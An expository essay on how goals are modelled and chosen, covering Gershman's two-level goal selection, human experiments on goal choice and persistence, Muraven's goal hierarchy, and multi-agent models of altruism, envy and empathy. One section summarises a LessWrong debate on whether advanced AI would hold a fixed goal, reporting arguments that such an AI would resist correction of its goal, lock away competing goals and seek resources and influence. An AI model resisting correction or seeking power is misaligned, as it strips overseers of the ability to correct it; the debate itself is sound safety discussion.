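| She adopts a new goal | The goals she has adopted so far | Where the goal came from, since the modeller had to give weaving a score before Ann thought of it |
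| Her standard changes | The standard she uses now | Why she would accept a standard that her old one might have rejected |

A drive function already handles needs that have been met, but the modeller has to write in any change to a new goal or standard by hand.

Recording the current goal in the state can also give the agent odd reasons to change or keep its goals. Suppose Ann can aim to fill her basket with berries, which she manages on six days in ten, or to sit under a tree, which she manages every day. A modeller might represent her changing goals with a function that scores 1 whenever she meets the goal she has that day. If Ann can influence her own goals, she maximises this function by adopting the goal of sitting under the tree. If the modeller instead scores all future days by today's goal, she will resist anything that might make her want something else. People do sometimes lower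 their ambitions or guard against future temptations, but they don't treat every change of goal in either of these ways.

### An outer process that picks goals

Gershman's theory of subjective functions has two levels. The inner process is ordinary reinforcement learning for a given goal state g. The agent receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the value of the goal, V_g. The outer process chooses g by maximising a function that Gershman calls "subjective" because it can depend on features of the agent, such as what the agent has learned so far.

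Gershman proposes that the outer process choose the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which favours goals that will go better than the agent predicts. If it chose the goal with the highest value instead, it would pick the nearest easy goal again and again, and Ann would keep walking to the same bush. He wants a function that makes a goal lose its appeal once the agent has mastered it, leads the agent to many different goals, and is hard to cheat by deciding that everything is rewarding.

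While Ann pursues a goal, she has an estimate V̂ of its value from each state. After each step she can compare this estimate with what happened:

δ_t = R_g(s_t) + γV̂_g(s_{t+1}) − V̂_g(s_t)

Here R_g is the reward for the chosen goal. The error δ_t is positive if the step went better than Ann predicted. The outer process adds up the errors she can expect, with the usual discounting:

U_g = E[ δ_0 + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 + … ]

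Most of this sum cancels, as the first two terms show:

δ_0 = R_g(s_0) + γV̂_g(s_1) − V̂_g(s_0)

γδ_1 = γR_g(s_1) + γ²V̂_g(s_2) − γV̂_g(s_1)

The term γV̂_g(s_1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Every later estimate cancels in the same way, which leaves the discounted rewards minus the first estimate. The expected sum of the discounted rewards is the true value of the goal, so

U_g = V_g(s_0) − V̂_g(s_0)

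The derivation assumes that the estimates stay within bounds and that Ann doesn't revise them while adding up the errors.

Suppose a distant grove is worth 0.8 to Ann, but she estimates its value at 0.5. A nearby bush is worth 0.9, which she knows. The expected prediction error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the grove and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the bush, so she goes to the grove even though the bush is worth more. If each trip halves the gap between her estimate and the true value, the error for the grove falls to 0.15 after one trip and 0.075 after two. Once she has learned the grove's value, she no longer prefers it to the bush.

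Once Ann has chosen the grove, no action can change her first estimate, so the policy that maximises U_g also maximises V_g. The inner process is then the fixed single-goal model. The difference between U_g and V_g affects her choices only when she compares goals.

An agent that cared only about surprise would ignore good goals that it already understood, so Gershman also considers a mixture, αV_g + (1 − α)U_g, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the grove's score starts at 0.55 and the bush's at 0.45. Ann visits the grove until her estimate of it passes 0.7, and then settles for the bush.

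One difficulty is how the outer process could know U_g. If Ann knew the grove was worth 0.8, she would correct her estimate of 0.5. She has to expect a pleasant surprise without knowing what it will be, perhaps by keeping a record of how often similar goals have surprised her. Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and leaves it to new experiments to test whether it predicts which goals people choose.

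The existing evidence fits the theory loosely. People get used to good things, and many prefer rising pay to falling pay even when the total is lower. But some explanations need convenient assumptions. People often avoid information that might disappoint them, which Gershman explains by supposing that they overestimate the value of their situation. Pigeons, by contrast, preferred an option that gave half as much food but signalled in advance whether food was coming, and he supposes that the birds underestimated its value. Unless someone measures the estimates separately, the theory can fit either result.

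Studies of play better support the idea of two levels. Researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to get a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children preferred pencils they had to jump for. In a similar task, children told to play followed a spiral on the floor to reach a box of stickers. The children chose goals that wasted effort by adult standards and then pursued them efficiently. This suggests that choosing a goal and pursuing it are separate processes, but it doesn't show that the children chose goals by expected prediction error.

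Gershman accepts that any two-level model of this kind can be flattened into one level by adding the goal and the relevant features of the agent to the state. He keeps two levels mainly because they make planning easier. If the patch has 1,000 states and Ann has 20 possible goals, the flat model has at least 20,000 states. With two levels, she only has to plan over 1,000 once she has chosen a goal. But she may continue with a bad goal because she isn't reconsidering it. People make this mistake too, which Gershman takes as a sign that the two-level model is psychologically plausible.

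Gershman also distinguishes his two-level model from the usual way of dividing a task into parts, in which an agent picks a subtask, such as foraging in one patch, but a single reward function still scores the result. In his model, choosing a goal changes what counts as a reward. He compares this to deciding to have a baby, which can radically alter what a person finds rewarding. But the outer function stays fixed, and each goal must already exist as a possible state. The theory therefore covers how Ann chooses among possible goals, but not how she might come to judge goals by a new standard.

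### How people pick goals

*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 175 undergraduates chose their own goals in a game about alchemy. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and tried a sequence of ingredients, and a flask then filled up or stayed empty. The researchers offered no reward for success. Four of the potions needed two ingredients, with 12 possible sequences, and the other two needed four ingredients, with 24 possible sequences.

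Earlier research had suggested that people choose tasks on which their results are improving. Molinaro and colleagues proposed that people also choose tasks based on "latent" progress, which they can infer before their results improve. For example, a player who has failed with nine of the 12 possible recipes for a potion has only three left to try.

The researchers fitted five models to the players' choices, all of which included how often the player had succeeded with each potion. The model that added latent progress received 63 per cent of the weight across players, one that also included relationships between recipes received 22 per cent, and the model with visible progress received 12 per cent. Most players favoured potions they hadn't mastered but were close to solving. Players chose each four-ingredient potion on about 19 per cent of turns and each two-ingredient potion on about 15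 per cent, although they succeeded less often with the longer recipes (33 per cent against 51). The difference in choices was modest (r = 0.27), and some of it would arise anyway if players kept trying each potion until they solved it, because longer recipes take more attempts.

Like Gershman's agent, these players tended to lose interest in goals they had mastered. But the model that fitted them best makes a potion especially attractive when a player has ruled out 11 of its 12 possible recipes. She then knows that the last one will work. If her estimate of the potion's value included this knowledge, success wouldn't surprise her, and expected prediction error would give her no reason to choose it. Gershman's agent would share the players' preference only if its estimates didn't yet include what it could work out.

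The players also differed. The largest group, 75 people, learned the recipes efficiently, while 39 switched often and learned little. Eight kept making the few potions they already knew. "Learn every recipe" would be a reasonable fixed goal function for much of the largest group's behaviour, but not for those eight, who had the same game and instructions. All the players chose goals from a menu, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people invent their own.

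### How people hold on to goals

People often keep a goal longer than they should. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, using a fishing game played by 30 people. On each turn the game offered different amounts of octopus, crab and fish. Players earned a reward only when they filled a net. The net could hold only one kind, so they had to empty it before switching to another. The amounts drifted gradually, but each also had a 10 per cent chance per turn of jumping sharply up or down.

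The researchers compared the players with a model that simulated possible future offers and chose whichever kind was likely to fill the net soonest, allowing for what a player would lose by emptying it. The model predicted choices better than simpler rules did, but every player was more reluctant to switch than the model was, and this extra reluctance grew as the net filled. The model used the exact process that generated the offers, which the players didn't know, and this might explain part of the difference.

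Commitment also seems to have changed what people noticed. In a second session, the three kinds of seafood flashed on the screen before each turn, and players reported where each had appeared. Although their answers had no effect on the fishing game, players located the kind they were collecting more accurately (by 0.42 standard deviations) and faster (by 0.61) than the others. Players with a larger advantage in accuracy also persisted more. The correlation was 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73, which is wide because the sample was small.

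As a net filled up, players responded less both to better offers elsewhere ("temptation") and to bad news about their current catch ("frustration"). The influence of better offers fell faster, by 0.63 standard deviations. The researchers also tested 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower central area at the front of the brain, were less committed to their current goal and did better at the game. The healthy players' commitment therefore seems to have depended partly on this area, and in this game it reduced their rewards.

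Emptying a net destroys past work, and people are known to persist to avoid such losses. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, removed this motive by letting people keep what they had collected. Participants drew cards to collect sets of seven cat, hat or car tokens, and earned points for each complete set. In every block of 30 rounds, one kind of token was easier to get than the others. In the most unequal blocks, its cards produced a token 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. The favoured kind changed with each block, and participants knew when a new block began.

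Suppose a player has five cat tokens and two hat tokens when hats become the favoured kind. To complete a set, she needs either two more cats, which will take ten rounds on average at 20 per cent, or five more hats, which will take just over six at 80 per cent. She should switch to hats, since she can come back to the cats later. In positions like this, participants usually chose the set with the most progress. The 44 people in the first experiment completed far fewer sets than a simulated player that looked ahead. The reported test result implies a gap of about two standard deviations. A second experiment, with 49 people, had a similar result.

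Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with what they call momentum. The value of a goal is the fraction completed multiplied by an estimate of how fast it is progressing:

momentum = progress × speed

If the player in the example knew the speeds accurately, the momentum would be 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for cats and 2/7 × 0.8 = 0.23 for hats, so she would switch to hats. But she learns the speeds from experience. If cats were favoured in the last block and her estimate of their speed has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.5, their momentum is still 5/7 × 0.5 = 0.36, and she continues with them.

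This model fitted the choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people looked ahead but learned the odds badly. All the models allowed for a habit of repeating the last choice, so momentum explains something beyond that habit. In a third experiment, the researchers told 67 people how unequal each block was, but not which kind was favoured. Participants did slightly better, though still worse than the simulated player. Momentum was the better description of 58 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent in the first experiment. The rest fitted a model that learned which token was easiest to get and stuck with it, and those participants completed more sets.

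The fourth experiment, with 39 people, used sets of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and another with six of eight cars both need two more tokens, but the first is halfway there and the second is three quarters of the way. The momentum model, which uses these fractions, again fitted best.

Relying on momentum is less foolish than these results suggest. In further simulations, the researchers let the odds drift, and an agent guided by momentum did almost as well as one that looked ahead. It fell behind when the odds reversed suddenly, as they did at the start of each block in the experiments. If most opportunities in everyday life change gradually, the habit may usually do little harm and save a good deal of calculation.

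People can also keep pursuing a goal after being explicitly told to drop it. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) had 192 people choose repeatedly between two actions, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some turns the goal was to seek reward, and only gold circles counted, each earning participants a point. On other turns the goal was to avoid punishment, and only black circles counted, each losing them a point. The current values stayed on the screen while participants decided, so they didn't have to remember them.

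Participants often kept avoiding black circles even when these were harmless. In a regression on turns where the goal had just changed, avoiding punishment regardless of the instructions had an effect of 0.33 on the log-odds of switching actions, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.45. The effect of seeking reward regardless of the instructions was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. When reward goals became more common, participants put more effort into pursuing them flexibly, but they did not do this for punishment goals.

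In simulations, a fully flexible agent earned about 40 per cent more than one that always pursued both goals. But an agent that was flexible about rewards and always avoided black circles escaped punishment just as often as the fully flexible one. Always pursuing the avoidance goal therefore has little downside for someone who mainly wants to avoid losses. People who worried more also tended to persist more in avoiding punishment, but this exploratory result lost significance under a stricter correction (p = 0.08) and needs a new study.

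A modeller could fit the choices of Sharp and colleagues' participants with one fixed function that always gives black circles a small penalty. This function would predict their choices better than the points they were earning would, but it would not show that they had been told to stop caring about black circles and had only partly done so.

### Why stubborn goals can be useful

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that persistence that looks irrational in a short experiment can be sensible over a lifetime. They distinguish commitment from the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue because one has already spent time or money. In one study they review, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing usually kept their goal, although they had invested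 nothing in it.

Committing to a goal saves thought. Someone who decides to cook lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other dish and concentrate on finding pasta. If the shop has none, she may drive to another without considering a different recipe. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite an experiment in which people tended to pick goals by habit, choosing what had been rewarding before, and then planned carefully how to reach them. Stable goals also help other people plan, because a housemate who has agreed to buy the pasta relies on her not changing her mind.

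Commitment also protects people from passing temptations. Many people value a reward roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + delay), which can reverse their preferences as time passes. Suppose Ann can have four berries in five hours or six berries in six hours. Their present values are 4/6 = 0.67 and 6/7 = 0.86, so she plans to wait for the six. Five hours later, the four are available immediately and worth 4, while the six are an hour away and worth 3. If she reconsiders then, she will take the four. An agent that discounts by γ^t never has this problem, because the relative value of two future rewards stays the same as both get closer. So only agents that depart from the standard model get this benefit from commitment, whereas saving thought matters to any agent with limited time to think.

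Concrete goals also help to motivate people. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once the game starts they want to win. A player would struggle to decide where to kick the ball by asking what would most benefit their health and friendships. Scoring is a much easier goal to act on, and progress towards it is rewarding in itself. But people may keep pursuing the concrete goal when it no longer serves its original purpose.

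An agent that never reconsidered would keep pursuing goals that were failing. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people check whether the current goal is going well enough, without constantly comparing it with every alternative. This fits the fishing game, in which bad news about the current catch kept more of its influence than good news about the others. If commitment exists for these reasons, it should be stronger when there are many alternatives to consider or when people expect temptation. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave this prediction for future research to test.

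These findings partly support the fixed single-goal model over short spans. People have many goals at once, but they treat the one they are pursuing as largely settled. "Fill this net with crab" is a good goal function for someone doing that, until the net is full or the crab runs out. "Earn as much as possible" would predict more switching than the researchers saw, even though the game rewarded earnings. A modeller using a fixed goal should choose one close to what the person is doing, and needs a separate account of when it ends and what replaces it. The fit is imperfect even over short spans, since people who avoided harmless black circles were still partly pursuing a goal that had been switched off.

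### How new goals grow out of old ones

Juechems and Summerfield could not explain how a person comes to want to be a lawyer. The psychologist Mark Muraven outlines an answer in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), which describes goals as a hierarchy. At the top are a few innate goals, such as survival, competence and connection with others. Each gives rise to more concrete goals. For example, someone who wants connection may try to make a friend, and therefore send a message to a person she has just met.

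Goals low in the hierarchy change easily. Someone building a shed who runs out of nails makes buying nails her priority, and if the shop is closed she may paint the trim instead. People try more ways of reaching goals higher in the hierarchy before giving them up. A lonely person, for example, calls another friend if the first doesn't answer the phone.

Muraven's *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) describes how the hierarchy grows. Infants have simple versions of the basic goals. An action tends to lose its effect with repetition, so they look for new ways to reach the same end. They also learn goals from rewards and from copying other people. The desire for competence that makes a baby explore may later lead an adult to take up a hobby. By this account, Ann learns to weave because picking berries no longer challenges her and she has seen a neighbour weaving.

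This accounts for new goals without requiring the modeller to score weaving in advance. If G_Ann scores competence, and weaving turns out to increase it, weaving can become a goal while G_Ann stays the same. Muraven's agents are closer to the fixed single-goal model than they first appear, because every goal below the top level is a means to a fixed one. The theory is less able to explain goals that persist after they stop serving their purpose, as when someone takes up running for her health and then trains through an injury. Sidgwick's point about sport may help, since a goal that began as a means can become rewarding in itself. Muraven leaves the details of this development to others, and neither paper tests the account in a simulation.

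Muraven also argues that people switch goals when they reach the current one, find it blocked, are reminded of another by a cue such as a phone's chime, or get tired. People have to suppress other goals while they pursue one, and he argues that this suppression weakens with time, so they eventually switch even if things are going well. The evidence on fatigue is disputed because attempts to repeat the experiments behind the idea have had mixed results. In the fishing game, commitment grew as players approached the end of a net. Both findings could be right if people tire over hours and become more committed over minutes, but no experiment described here measured both.

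Muraven recommends this design for AI because an agent with several conflicting goals would be less likely to pursue one of them obsessively. But an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its goals may still serve only one of them, so any balance would have to come from something like fatigue or a drive function. Muraven also argues that an AI with human goals would be aligned with human interests from the start. However, the human motives he lists include dominance, which few people would want to give a powerful machine.

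### Would an advanced AI have a fixed goal?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that it will have one final goal that never changes. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can deal with as wide a range of problems as people can.) Nostalgebraist describes the assumed AI as having a "wrapper", an outermost process that directs all its abilities toward one goal, which nothing the AI learns can change.

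nostalgebraist objects that the wrapper doesn't explain the abilities. An AI that wants to make paperclips may play excellent chess, but wanting paperclips doesn't tell it how to win. People can plan across many areas of life without a wrapper, and they often welcome changes in their goals. The question matters because an AI with a fixed goal would resist correction if that goal were wrong, whereas one more like a person might be uncertain about its values and open to persuasion.

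In one of the main replies, Rob Bensinger argued that goals may start out unstable and become fixed later. He compared an agent whose goals change to several agents competing for control. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf with different goals at every full moon. If Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Alice therefore has a reason to lock up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Any of these outcomes would be more stable than the original situation.

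This argument depends on what the changing goals are about. Alice and the werewolf conflict because each cares about the switch even when the other is in charge. If Alice cared only about what happened while she was human, she would have little reason to interfere with the werewolf. Many human goals are similarly limited in time. Someone who wants to win this afternoon's game doesn't usually want to make herself care about it forever. The argument is stronger for goals that concern the distant future, and for agents that can rewrite themselves.

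Another reply used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed. An agent that judges every change by its present goal will likewise refuse to change that goal. nostalgebraist had already accepted this point, but replied that it explains why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, not why an AI would have such a goal in the first place.

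The same reply described an AI that could change its mind without changing its final goal. It would try to do what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. It might be 95 per cent sure that fetching someone a coffee would please them, but still hold back if there were a small chance that it had misunderstood and would cause a disaster. From outside, its goals would seem to change as it learned, but only its beliefs would. An AI with a fixed goal can therefore have the openness to persuasion that nostalgebraist hopes for, if the goal refers to something the AI still has to discover.

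Quintin Pope questioned whether minds have separate, well-defined goals. He thinks that a learning system has a range of values, which vary with the situation and develop as the system meets new situations. A person can't use rules such as "don't steal" to decide which charity to support, so she may turn to a more general theory, such as the view that one should produce as much happiness as possible. If that theory conflicts with her older values on questions she had already settled, she may revise it, limit it to new cases or reject it. This suggests that people accept a new standard for judging goals because their existing values don't settle a new problem, and that those values shape the standard they adopt. Pope expects AI systems to go through something similar.

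Other replies accepted that goals might change but doubted that this would make AI safe. An AI with shifting goals could still seek resources and influence, which are useful for almost any goal. To have a large effect on the world, it would also have to work toward roughly the same outcome for some time, so it would behave at least somewhat like an agent with a single goal.

A later reviewer of the thread thought that any general pull towards a fixed goal would be tiny compared with the influence of the goals people deliberately specify, because what an AI system learns depends heavily on its training data. This is a reason to doubt that training would produce a fixed goal directly. Bensinger's argument could still hold, because it allows training to produce unstable goals. It concerns what the system does afterwards, if it can modify itself and cares about what happens after its present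 goals have changed.

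## Goals that depend on other agents

Ann wanted to weave after watching a neighbour make a basket, so other people can affect what she wants as well as what she gets. The standard model leaves out their influence on what she wants, because the modeller fixes her goal function, G_Ann, before the run begins.

How serious the omission is depends on how the goals are connected. If Ann cares how many berries Ben gets, the modeller can still write her goal function on its own. This is harder if each forager cares how satisfied the other is, and harder still if one of them can change what the other wants.

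### A weight on the other's return

The simplest way to make Ann care about Ben is to add his return to hers, multiplied by a weight w. At γ = 0.6, lasting restraint returns 2.5 to each forager, while a lone greedy forager gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. If Ben is restrained, Ann now values restraint at 2.5 + 2.5w and greed at 3 + w. Restraint is her best response when

2.5 + 2.5w ≥ 3 + w, which means w ≥ 1/3.

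Two foragers who each value the other's berries at least a third as much as their own can therefore preserve the patch, but they may still strip it. If Ben is greedy and Ann weights his berries by w, she values restraint at 1 + 3w and greed at 2 + 2w. Greed is worth more to her whenever w is below 1, and the same holds for Ben, so joint greed is also an equilibrium.

Concern for others can't fully replace patience. When w is 1, each forager cares about the other's reward as much as its own, so it wants the largest total. Lasting restraint gives a total of 2/(1 − γ), and greed by either or both gives 4. If γ is below 1/2, greed gives the larger total, so the foragers will still strip the patch.

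In the reward-sharing experiments of Willis and colleagues, an agent that keeps a fraction s of its reward in a group of n gives each other agent's reward a weight w of (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)) relative to its own. The estimated threshold is therefore a w of about 0.5 for Clean Up and 0.4 for Commons Harvest. Giving more weight to others' rewards didn't help. In each game, new agents trained at the threshold did better than new agents that each received the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everybody's work can't easily tell whether its own actions helped, and may become lazy.

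### Caring how satisfied the other is

Ann may care about more than Ben's berries. In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020), two people go out to dinner, and each cares about everything that contributes to the other's satisfaction, including the other's concern for them. Let g₁ and g₂ be what Ann and Ben get for themselves, and U₁ and U₂ their total satisfaction:

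U₁ = g₁ + aU₂

U₂ = g₂ + bU₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = g₁ + a·g₂ + abU₁, and so

U₁ = (g₁ + a·g₂)/(1 − ab)

Suppose Ann gets 3 from the harvest, Ben gets 1, and a and b are both 0.5. Then U₁ is 3.5/0.75, or about 4.67, and U₂ is about 3.33. Each utility is larger than what that agent got because Ann's satisfaction pleases Ben, which pleases Ann again. Each time around this loop adds a quarter as much as the time before, so Ann's utility is 3.5 + 0.875 + 0.219 + … ≈ 4.67.

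If each agent cares about the other's satisfaction as much as their own berries, a and b are both 1. The equations become U₁ = 3 + U₂ and U₂ = 1 + U₁, so U₁ = 4 + U₁. No finite number satisfies this, because each increase in one agent's satisfaction raises the other's by the same amount, which then raises the first agent's again, without end.

Weights of 2 cause a less obvious problem, which *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) takes from earlier work by the economist David Pearce. The equations then have a solution, U₁ = −(g₁ + 2g₂)/3, but it implies that giving either forager more berries makes both less satisfied. No plausible process would produce this solution. If Ann lost a berry, her satisfaction would fall by 1, so Ben's would fall by 2, so hers would fall by another 4, and so on without end.

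With positive weights, the formula makes sense only if ab is below 1. A mother could give her son's satisfaction a weight of 2, as long as he gave hers a weight below a half. Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) studies when such equations determine a unique utility for each person.

Other kinds of link can allow several solutions. Vásquez and Weretka's *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* (2020) uses interdependent utilities to represent emotional contagion. In one of its examples, which Ray and Vohra discuss, each person's satisfaction is the square root of the other's. Both satisfactions can then be 0, or both can be 1, so the same events could leave the pair miserable or happy. A modeller would have to add either the pair's mood to the state or a rule for choosing between the solutions.

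When mutual concern has a single solution, Ann acts exactly as if she put a weight of a on Ben's berries, because dividing by 1 − ab doesn't affect how she ranks outcomes. Nobody could tell from her choices whether she cared about his berries or his happiness. This changes if Ben also gives a weight of c to the satisfaction of a third person, Cleo. Ann will then act as if Cleo's berries had a weight of ac, even if she cares about Cleo only through Ben.

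Some decision theorists would count only what other people get for themselves, to avoid double counting and endless comparisons. Simon and colleagues answer that the equations can usually be solved, and that total satisfaction represents the other person's preferences more accurately. The worry about double counting still applies to anyone who adds up satisfaction to judge what is best for a group, because the sum favours people whom others care about. If Ben cares about Ann with a weight of 0.5 and she doesn't care about him, each of her berries adds 1.5 to the total, while each of his adds 1.

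Ray and Vohra proved a surprising theorem about such groups. Suppose each agent's satisfaction depends only on its own action and on how satisfied the others are, and the equations linking their satisfaction always have one stable solution, which changes continuously as their actions change. Then in any equilibrium, no agent can be made better off without making another worse off, even if the agents envy or hate each other. The theorem doesn't cover the berry patch, because Ben's greed leaves Ann with fewer berries however satisfied he is. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that equilibria usually have this property.

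Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) represent altruism as a rule that turns another person's preferences into one's own. A parent following the same rule for two children might want music lessons for one and a football for the other, because the children want different things. Nobody can specify what the parent wants for a child without knowing what that child wants.

### Envy and guilt

People may also care how their share compares with someone else's. Behavioural economists represent this with a formula that *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies to two-person dilemmas:

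U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is what the person gets and x_j is what the other gets. The number α measures envy, the dislike of having less, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more.

Under the formula, with the foragers' returns at γ = 0.6, greed is worth 3 − 2β to Ann if only she is greedy, and lasting restraint by both is still worth 2.5. Restraint is therefore her best response to restraint when her guilt, β, is at least 1/4. Envy, α, strengthens her preference for greed when Ben is greedy, because restraint is then worth 1 − 2α to her and greed is worth 2.

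Envy can be more useful when agents can punish each other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the formula to Markov games. They first had to deal with timing. If Ann picks a berry at noon and Ben picks one a minute later, comparing rewards step by step would make Ann feel guilty and then envious, and Ben envious and then guilty, although they did equally well. The researchers therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

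e_t = γλe_{t−1} + r_t

The number λ helps determine how quickly the rewards fade. Each agent could see everyone's total, and its envy and guilt were averages over the other agents.

Groups of five agents played two games similar to Clean Up and Commons Harvest, in which they could also fine one another. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both. In the cleaning game, guilt increased cooperation but envy didn't. In the harvesting game, guilt helped slightly when all five agents felt it, but envy helped much more, even when only one agent was envious. Envious agents immediately fined others for taking too much.

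Part of the benefit seems to come from making the problem easier to learn. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so a learner may never connect the two. Guilt and fines come early enough to serve as a warning. People can often foresee the damage without one, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human motives. The values that worked best, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, also came from a search for good results rather than from measurements of people.

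The formula works less well when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years for an earlier conviction whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. According to the formula, the betrayer should feel envy and the victim guilt.

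Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's running total against the lowest and highest totals it has had so far. If each prisoner's sentence is measured against the best and worst he could have received, the betrayer scores 1 and the victim 0. They also hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard, and give agents local feedback instead of knowledge of everyone's rewards. Cooperation emerged faster with these changes in their unequal games. But rescaling is itself a judgement about fairness. If Ben can reach only a few bushes, he and Ann may count as equal even though she has ten times as many berries.

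Inequity aversion is still a standard baseline. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses it alongside purely selfish agents and agents that each receive the group's average reward.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

Someone who knows that another person is hungry may still not care. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man separated the two in simulations of agents with bodily needs, first in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and then in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Each agent had a drive function and earned rewards when its drive fell. In some conditions an agent could observe its partner's energy, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. In others, which they call affective empathy, half of the partner's drive counted as its own:

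D = D_own + 0.5 D_partner

They tested agents with neither kind of empathy, with each kind alone and with both, in three environments.

The simplest environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step must either eat it or pass it to the Partner, which cannot act. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and its energy then stays low until it gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

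In the second environment, the Possessor has to carry food along a row of five positions to a Partner trapped at the far end. In the third, both agents roam an open field and can feed each other. If an agent's energy falls too far, it can't move and needs its partner to bring food. Occasional accidents can also leave an agent in this state.

Agents helped their partners in all three environments, but only when their drives were linked. Agents that could observe their partner's energy but had no linked drive did no better than agents without either kind of empathy. In the simplest environment, a Possessor with a linked drive that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, as a precaution. A Possessor that could see it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

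Observing wasn't enough in the monkey-like environment because the Possessor gains from passing food only when the agents' drives are linked. An agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, a difference of 2.94. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. Passing the food gives the Possessor a one-in-ten chance of low energy, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. With linked drives, the Partner's recovery is worth half of 2.94, or 1.47, to the Possessor, far more than it expects to lose. Without the link, the recovery is worth nothing to it. The Possessor doesn't lose by letting the run end either, because its energy is already high and its drive has no further to fall.

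In this environment, observation alone fails because the researchers defined a reward that doesn't depend on the Partner, so the agent has no use for information about the Partner. The open field is a more interesting test because an agent there might later need rescuing, which gives it a possible selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Agents without linked drives still didn't learn to help there.

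In these experiments, the simulation gave agents direct access to their partner's energy. The 2025 paper adds a version in which they had to infer it. A fixed formula turned each agent's energy into an outward expression, represented by five numbers, and the formula was the same for both agents. The Possessor learned to read expressions by comparing its own with its own energy, and then applied what it had learned to the Partner. In the row of five positions, the runs lasted this many steps on average:

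| The Possessor's empathy | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Has a linked drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A Partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats would starve after 333 steps, which is about how long the runs in the first row lasted. Training helped when the drives were linked, but the results varied widely between runs. Even an untrained reader, which produced arbitrary estimates of the Partner's energy, led to some helping here, though not in the simplest environment. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and have no firm explanation.

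The method depends on the two agents expressing their needs in the same way. If Ben smiled when he was hungry and Ann smiled when she was full, she would feed him at the wrong times.

Linked drives don't require a new kind of goal function. If the state includes both bodies, the drive D is a fixed function of that state, much like a weight on another agent's return. Each agent responds to the other's own drive, not to the other's total, so there is no repeated feedback between them to sum.

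### Choosing goals that fit together

When agents choose their own goals, one agent's goal may be impossible unless another agent chooses a compatible one. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, using two autotelic agents (agents that set their own goals) in a room with six landmarks. At the start of each training run, each agent picked one of 21 goals at random. Six goals required reaching a single landmark. The other 15 required reaching two, which took both agents and earned twice the reward.

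Agents that choose their goals independently pick the same cooperative goal in only 15 of 441 cases, or about 3 per cent. Some different goals are also compatible, but in many runs at least one agent cannot achieve its goal. The researchers tested the trained agents by giving both the same goal. Agents that had chosen independently during training earned an average reward of 0.83. Those given matching goals in half of their training runs earned 0.91, and those always given matching goals earned 0.92.

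Independent agents might have done worse because they couldn't tell whether they had failed through their own mistakes or because their partner had a different goal. To test this, the researchers showed each agent both goals. The agents learned to recognise impossible combinations of goals but did hardly any better, which suggests that they mainly lacked practice at goals they could achieve together.

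Nisioti and colleagues then let the agents coordinate. Before each run, a randomly chosen leader picked a goal and sent the follower a message. The follower then chose its own goal. The messages had no meaning at first, but each agent kept a table of how much reward it had earned with each pairing of goal and message. Neither agent saw the other's goal or earned anything for agreeing, yet the messages acquired shared meanings, and the agents finished with a score of 0.91.

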